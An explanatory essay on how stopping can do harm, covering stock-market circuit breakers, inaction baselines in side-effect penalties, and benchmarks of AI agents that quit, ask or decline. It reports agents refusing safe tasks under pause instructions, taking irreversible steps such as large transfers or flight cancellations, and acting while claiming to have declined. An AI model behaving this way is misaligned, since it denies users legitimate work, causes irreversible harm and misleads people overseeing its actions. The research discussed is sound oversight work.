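On 4 January 2016, the first day of China's stock market circuit breaker, the index fell 5% and trading stopped. After trading resumed, the index took only seven minutes to reach the 7% limit, according to Bloomberg's *China's seven-minute selling frenzy that shook global markets* (2016). Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016) reports that three days later the breaker ended trading less than half an hour after the market opened. The regulator suspended the breaker that evening.

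The Conversation's *China's stock market is in for a turbulent 2016* argues that the breaker gave shareholders a reason to sell sooner. Suppose an investor expects to gain 0.5% by waiting an hour for a better price, but would lose 4% if a halt came first, perhaps because she needs the cash that day. If $h$ is the probability of a halt, selling at once is better when

$$h > \frac{0.5}{0.5+4} \approx 11\%$$

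Her sale pushes the index slightly closer to the limit, which raises $h$ for everyone else. Economists call this the magnet effect. In China, every investor also had 15 minutes during the first halt to think about the second.

The best support for the magnet effect, in which a possible trading halt draws prices towards the limit that triggers it, comes from Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024). *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* compares a model market with and without a circuit breaker. With the breaker, prices became much more volatile as they neared the limit, which made a halt more likely, and trading increased sharply. Real market data supported the model's predictions. A second theoretical paper, *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, also finds that the existence of a halt is enough to produce the effect.

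Studies of actual collapses mostly agree, but they have less data. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* examined the halts of 4 and 7 January and found that they delayed price discovery and contributed to volatility. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) studied a small group of stocks that hit their own daily price ceilings during a market collapse. On one measure, the pull towards those ceilings was six times as strong when the index came within 3% of triggering a market-wide halt.

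The main objection is that a market falling fast enough will reach any limit, whether or not investors fear a halt. China's regulator said the breaker was not the main reason for the slump. BOFIT's figures partly support this, since the breaker would have suspended trading 20 times during the previous summer, when investors had no halt to fear. But the regulator also admitted that the breaker had amplified volatility, and it had little reason to say so if it were untrue. The breaker probably made a bad fall faster, but two days of trading are too few to show by how much.

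China's limits were also unusually close together. *Just another bad day in the office for China's lonely stock traders* (Monash Lens, 2017) describes US rules that stop trading for 15 minutes after a 7% fall, for another 15 after 13%, and for the rest of the day after 20%. At the pace Bloomberg reports for 4 January, a market would take 21 minutes to fall from the first US limit to the second. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* suggests triggering the halt at a set level of volatility instead of a set price, which weakens the pull toward a halt.

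In the model of Chen and colleagues, a circuit breaker can still leave investors better off overall, though it can also leave them worse off. A stop with a publicly known trigger can do harm before it happens. This is rarely a concern on a road, where the driver behind usually can't predict the stop.

### "Do nothing" as a reference point

Researchers in reinforcement learning often treat inaction as a neutral reference. An agent trained only to cross a room quickly may break a vase on the way, because its reward does not mention vases. To discourage such side effects without listing them all, researchers subtract a penalty for changing the surroundings. In the version by Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, the agent receives

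$$r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\, d(s_{t+1};s'_{t+1})$$

where $r$ is the reward for the task, $d$ measures how far the new state $s_{t+1}$ is from a baseline state $s'_{t+1}$, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. The result depends heavily on the baseline:

- **The starting state.** The agent tries to keep everything as it was. In a simulated restaurant, it took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt before a customer could eat it.
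- **Inaction from the start.** The agent compares the world with one in which it never acted. It earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt, then put the vase back to break, because the vase would have broken without it.
- **Stepwise inaction.** The agent compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. It left the sushi alone and kept the vase safe.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, introduced the stepwise baseline. Their penalty is

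$$\text{Penalty}(s,a)=\sum_i \left|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|$$

where $Q_i(s,a)$ is how well the agent could still achieve some other goal $i$ after action $a$, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. With this baseline and enough planning ahead, their agent avoided the side effect in all five of their small grid worlds. With either of the other two baselines, it failed in at least one.

But doing nothing can be harmful. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any point would cause a crash. The agent would not be penalized for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway.

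A small calculation shows how much the penalty depends on the choice of baseline. Suppose there are two other goals, keeping the car intact and keeping the seats clean, each scored from 0 to 10. The last three columns give the penalty under three baselines, counting only losses.

| Action | Car, seats | Baseline: do nothing | Baseline: stop in the lane | Baseline: follow the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
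| Steer smoothly | 10, 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Steer abruptly and spill the coffee | 10, 4 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Stop in the lane | 7, 10 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Do nothing and crash | 1, 1 | 0 | 15 | 18 |

In each column, the harm done by the baseline action goes unpenalised. If the baseline is doing nothing, no action is penalised, not even the crash. If the baseline is stopping in the lane, the spilled coffee carries a penalty of 6 points but the stop carries none, even though another vehicle might hit the car.

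Turner and colleagues count gains as well as losses, because an agent penalized only for losses has no reason to accept being switched off. Counting gains makes the problem in the driving example worse. Compared with crashing, smooth steering changes the scores by 18 points and spilling the coffee changes them by 12, so the careful driver gets the larger penalty. Turner and colleagues divide the penalty by the total score for doing nothing, here 2, and by default multiply it by 0.67. The penalty for smooth steering is then about 6 points of reward, and unless the task's own reward makes up for this, the agent gets more reward by crashing.

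Following the road is a better baseline, but Krakovna and colleagues note that such baselines are hard to define without reference to a particular task. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) states that the baseline represents what happens by default "rather than a safe course of action", and leaves open how to choose it. The baseline is meant to keep the agent from being penalized for harm it did not cause, which is a reasonable way to assign responsibility but doesn't make inaction safe. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts the weight of the penalty while the agent operates, which helps only if the baseline action is sensible.

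### Agents that quit, ask or decline

For a language-model agent, stopping can mean quitting the task, asking a question or declining one step. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested quitting with 12 models and 144 simulated tasks, such as making payments or unlocking doors. The instructions for each task left out something important. In one, a user asks the agent to send all his Bitcoin to the address saved in a note, but the note contains two addresses.

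With ordinary instructions, the agent in this example assumed the first address was right and sent the money. When told that it could quit, it noticed the ambiguity but still sent the money. It stopped and asked only when told that it must quit if it could not rule out harm or needed more information.

Another language model scored safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. Across the 12 models, merely allowing agents to quit raised safety by 0.17 on average. The stricter instructions raised safety by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. The table shows the effect of the stricter instructions on five of the models.

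| Model | Safety | Helpfulness | Tasks it quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.85 → 1.14 | 1.06 → 1.12 | 19% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.78 → 0.81 | 0% |

The small average loss in helpfulness is a little misleading because it combines six proprietary models, which lost about 0.10 on average, with six open ones, which mostly quit far less often and gained about 0.04. More importantly, every task was risky and incomplete, so an agent that quit was usually right to do so. The experiment therefore didn't measure how often the same instructions would make an agent abandon an ordinary task.

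*Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) tested seven models on 120 hazardous scenarios, in which some information, check or permission was missing, and 24 safe ones, in which the user had supplied it and the agent should complete the task. With an instruction to pause before risky steps, GPT-4o held back in 83% of the hazardous scenarios, up from 53%, but completed only one of the safe tasks (4%), down from 19 (79%). Claude Opus 4.6 went from seven safe tasks to two, while Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 11 to 15.

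With only 24 safe tasks, the exact percentages are unreliable, but a fall from 19 to one is too large to be chance. The wording of the instructions may explain part of the difference between the two studies, since Bonagiri and colleagues also told agents not to quit if they could first gather information safely. A company that adds a "stop if unsure" instruction should therefore test it on tasks where the agent should continue.

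*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes such a comparison with 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differ in one detail, so that the agent should act in one and decline or ask in the other. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs. On average, models were right in 81% of the tasks where they should act and 59% of those where they should not.

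The models declined most readily when they lacked a suitable tool and least readily when two pieces of evidence conflicted. They were no more careful when a mistake would change something, such as by deleting a file, than when it would only produce a wrong report. In one test, three models tried to transfer $5 million, and the transfer failed only because the simulated account's balance was too low.

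Asking is more useful than quitting if the agent asks the right question. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, removed or obscured three to five pieces of information in each of 300 programming and database tasks. Agents could get each piece back by asking a simulated person about it. With complete information, four leading models solved 86–91% of the database tasks within three attempts. When they had to work out what to ask, they solved at most 39% of the database tasks and at most 12% of the programming tasks.

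Part of the fall occurs because an agent has to find every gap. If it has a 60% chance of finding each of four gaps, independently, it finds all four only 13% of the time. But the models also asked too few questions. GPT-5.4 found only about a quarter of the gaps and usually guessed and started work. Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model to ask better questions and complete more tasks, so the weakness can be at least partly corrected.

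These tests mostly used models that newer ones have since surpassed. *SWE-Clar* (2026) tests GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and seven other models on 100 software projects with incomplete requirements, with separate scores for how well they clarify the requirements and for the software they build. Even an agent that asks all the right questions needs someone to answer them, and a thousand agents asking at once could create a queue like the one San Francisco's robotaxis created.

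### What a stopped program leaves behind

All these experiments treat stopping mainly as a decision about whether to act. Stopping is usually harmless before the first action, but halfway through a task it can be worse than finishing or never starting.

A program might move €100 between two accounts by subtracting it from one and then adding it to the other. If it stops between the two steps, the money is in neither account. The program may also hold a lock, which keeps other programs from changing the same records. If it stops without releasing the lock, those programs have to wait. If they send 20 requests a second, 2,400 are waiting after two minutes. Once the lock is released, a system that can handle 25 requests a second needs another eight minutes to catch up, because new ones keep arriving at 20 a second.

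Other services may depend on the stopped program without sharing any records with it. For example, when a login service stops, people can't log in to the programs that use it to check passwords, even though those programs still work.

A stop can also destroy work. A long calculation that stops after nine hours may have to begin again unless it has saved its progress at a checkpoint. Saving often wastes time, and saving rarely means losing more work. If a checkpoint takes $C$ minutes, the program saves every $T$ minutes and it stops unexpectedly every $M$ minutes on average, the share of time lost is roughly

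$$\frac{C}{T}+\frac{T}{2M}$$

which is smallest when $T=\sqrt{2CM}$. With half a minute per checkpoint and a stop every 400 minutes, the program should save every 20 minutes and will lose about 5% of its time.

### Undoing a half-finished task

Databases solve the problem of the missing €100 with transactions, which group several changes so that either all of them take effect or none does. If the program stops before the transaction is complete, the database rolls it back, restoring both accounts. This makes stopping a very good default at any point in the transfer.

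Rollback works only on what the database controls. It cannot recall an email, a Bitcoin payment or a package that has left the warehouse. A program can sometimes compensate with a second action, such as a refund or a correction, but by then the recipient may already have read the email, or another passenger may have taken the seat that an agent gave up.

An agent should therefore generally finish the reversible steps before taking the first irreversible one. In one of Liu and colleagues' tasks, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking contradicted each other. If an agent checks the instructions and books the new flight before cancelling the old one, stopping halfway leaves the traveller with two flights instead of none. The second ticket costs money, but that is usually easier to put right than having no flight. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian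 recommend that the agent get everything ready, then pause before the first irreversible step, state exactly what it will change and ask for approval.

After an irreversible step, stopping may no longer be the best default. If an agent changing a flight booking has cancelled the old flight and a seat on the new one is still available, booking it is probably safer than waiting an hour for the user to reply. Designers could let an agent stop freely while it is only reading or preparing, but require it to finish a short, fixed set of steps once it has begun to make permanent changes. That requirement is risky when the reason to stop is that the agent's instructions were wrong, since finishing would add to the damage.

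Sometimes the agent doesn't know whether a step took effect. If it sends a payment and stops before the confirmation arrives, it might pay twice if it tries again. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian suggest one limited check, such as looking up the payment, and handing the task to a person if the result is still unclear. A bank can also give each payment a unique reference and ignore repeats, so the agent can safely try again.

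Restarting a stopped program can be dangerous, as it can be for cars. To keep a stopped program from blocking others forever, engineers can make its lock expire after, say, 30 seconds. But if the program was only paused, it may resume after 40 seconds and overwrite changes that another program has made in the meantime. The database can prevent this by numbering the locks and rejecting changes made under an old one.

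When software can't repair the situation, a person has to, and that person needs to know what the agent has already done. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian want the handover to include what the agent attempted, which condition it could not meet and what the person has to decide. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that agents often fail to provide this information. In 18% of the runs in which an agent should have declined, it held back but did not clearly refuse or ask for clarification, so the user might not realise that the task was unfinished. In another 2.6%, the agent acted and then claimed to have declined, so a user who believed the claim would have no reason to look for changes to undo.
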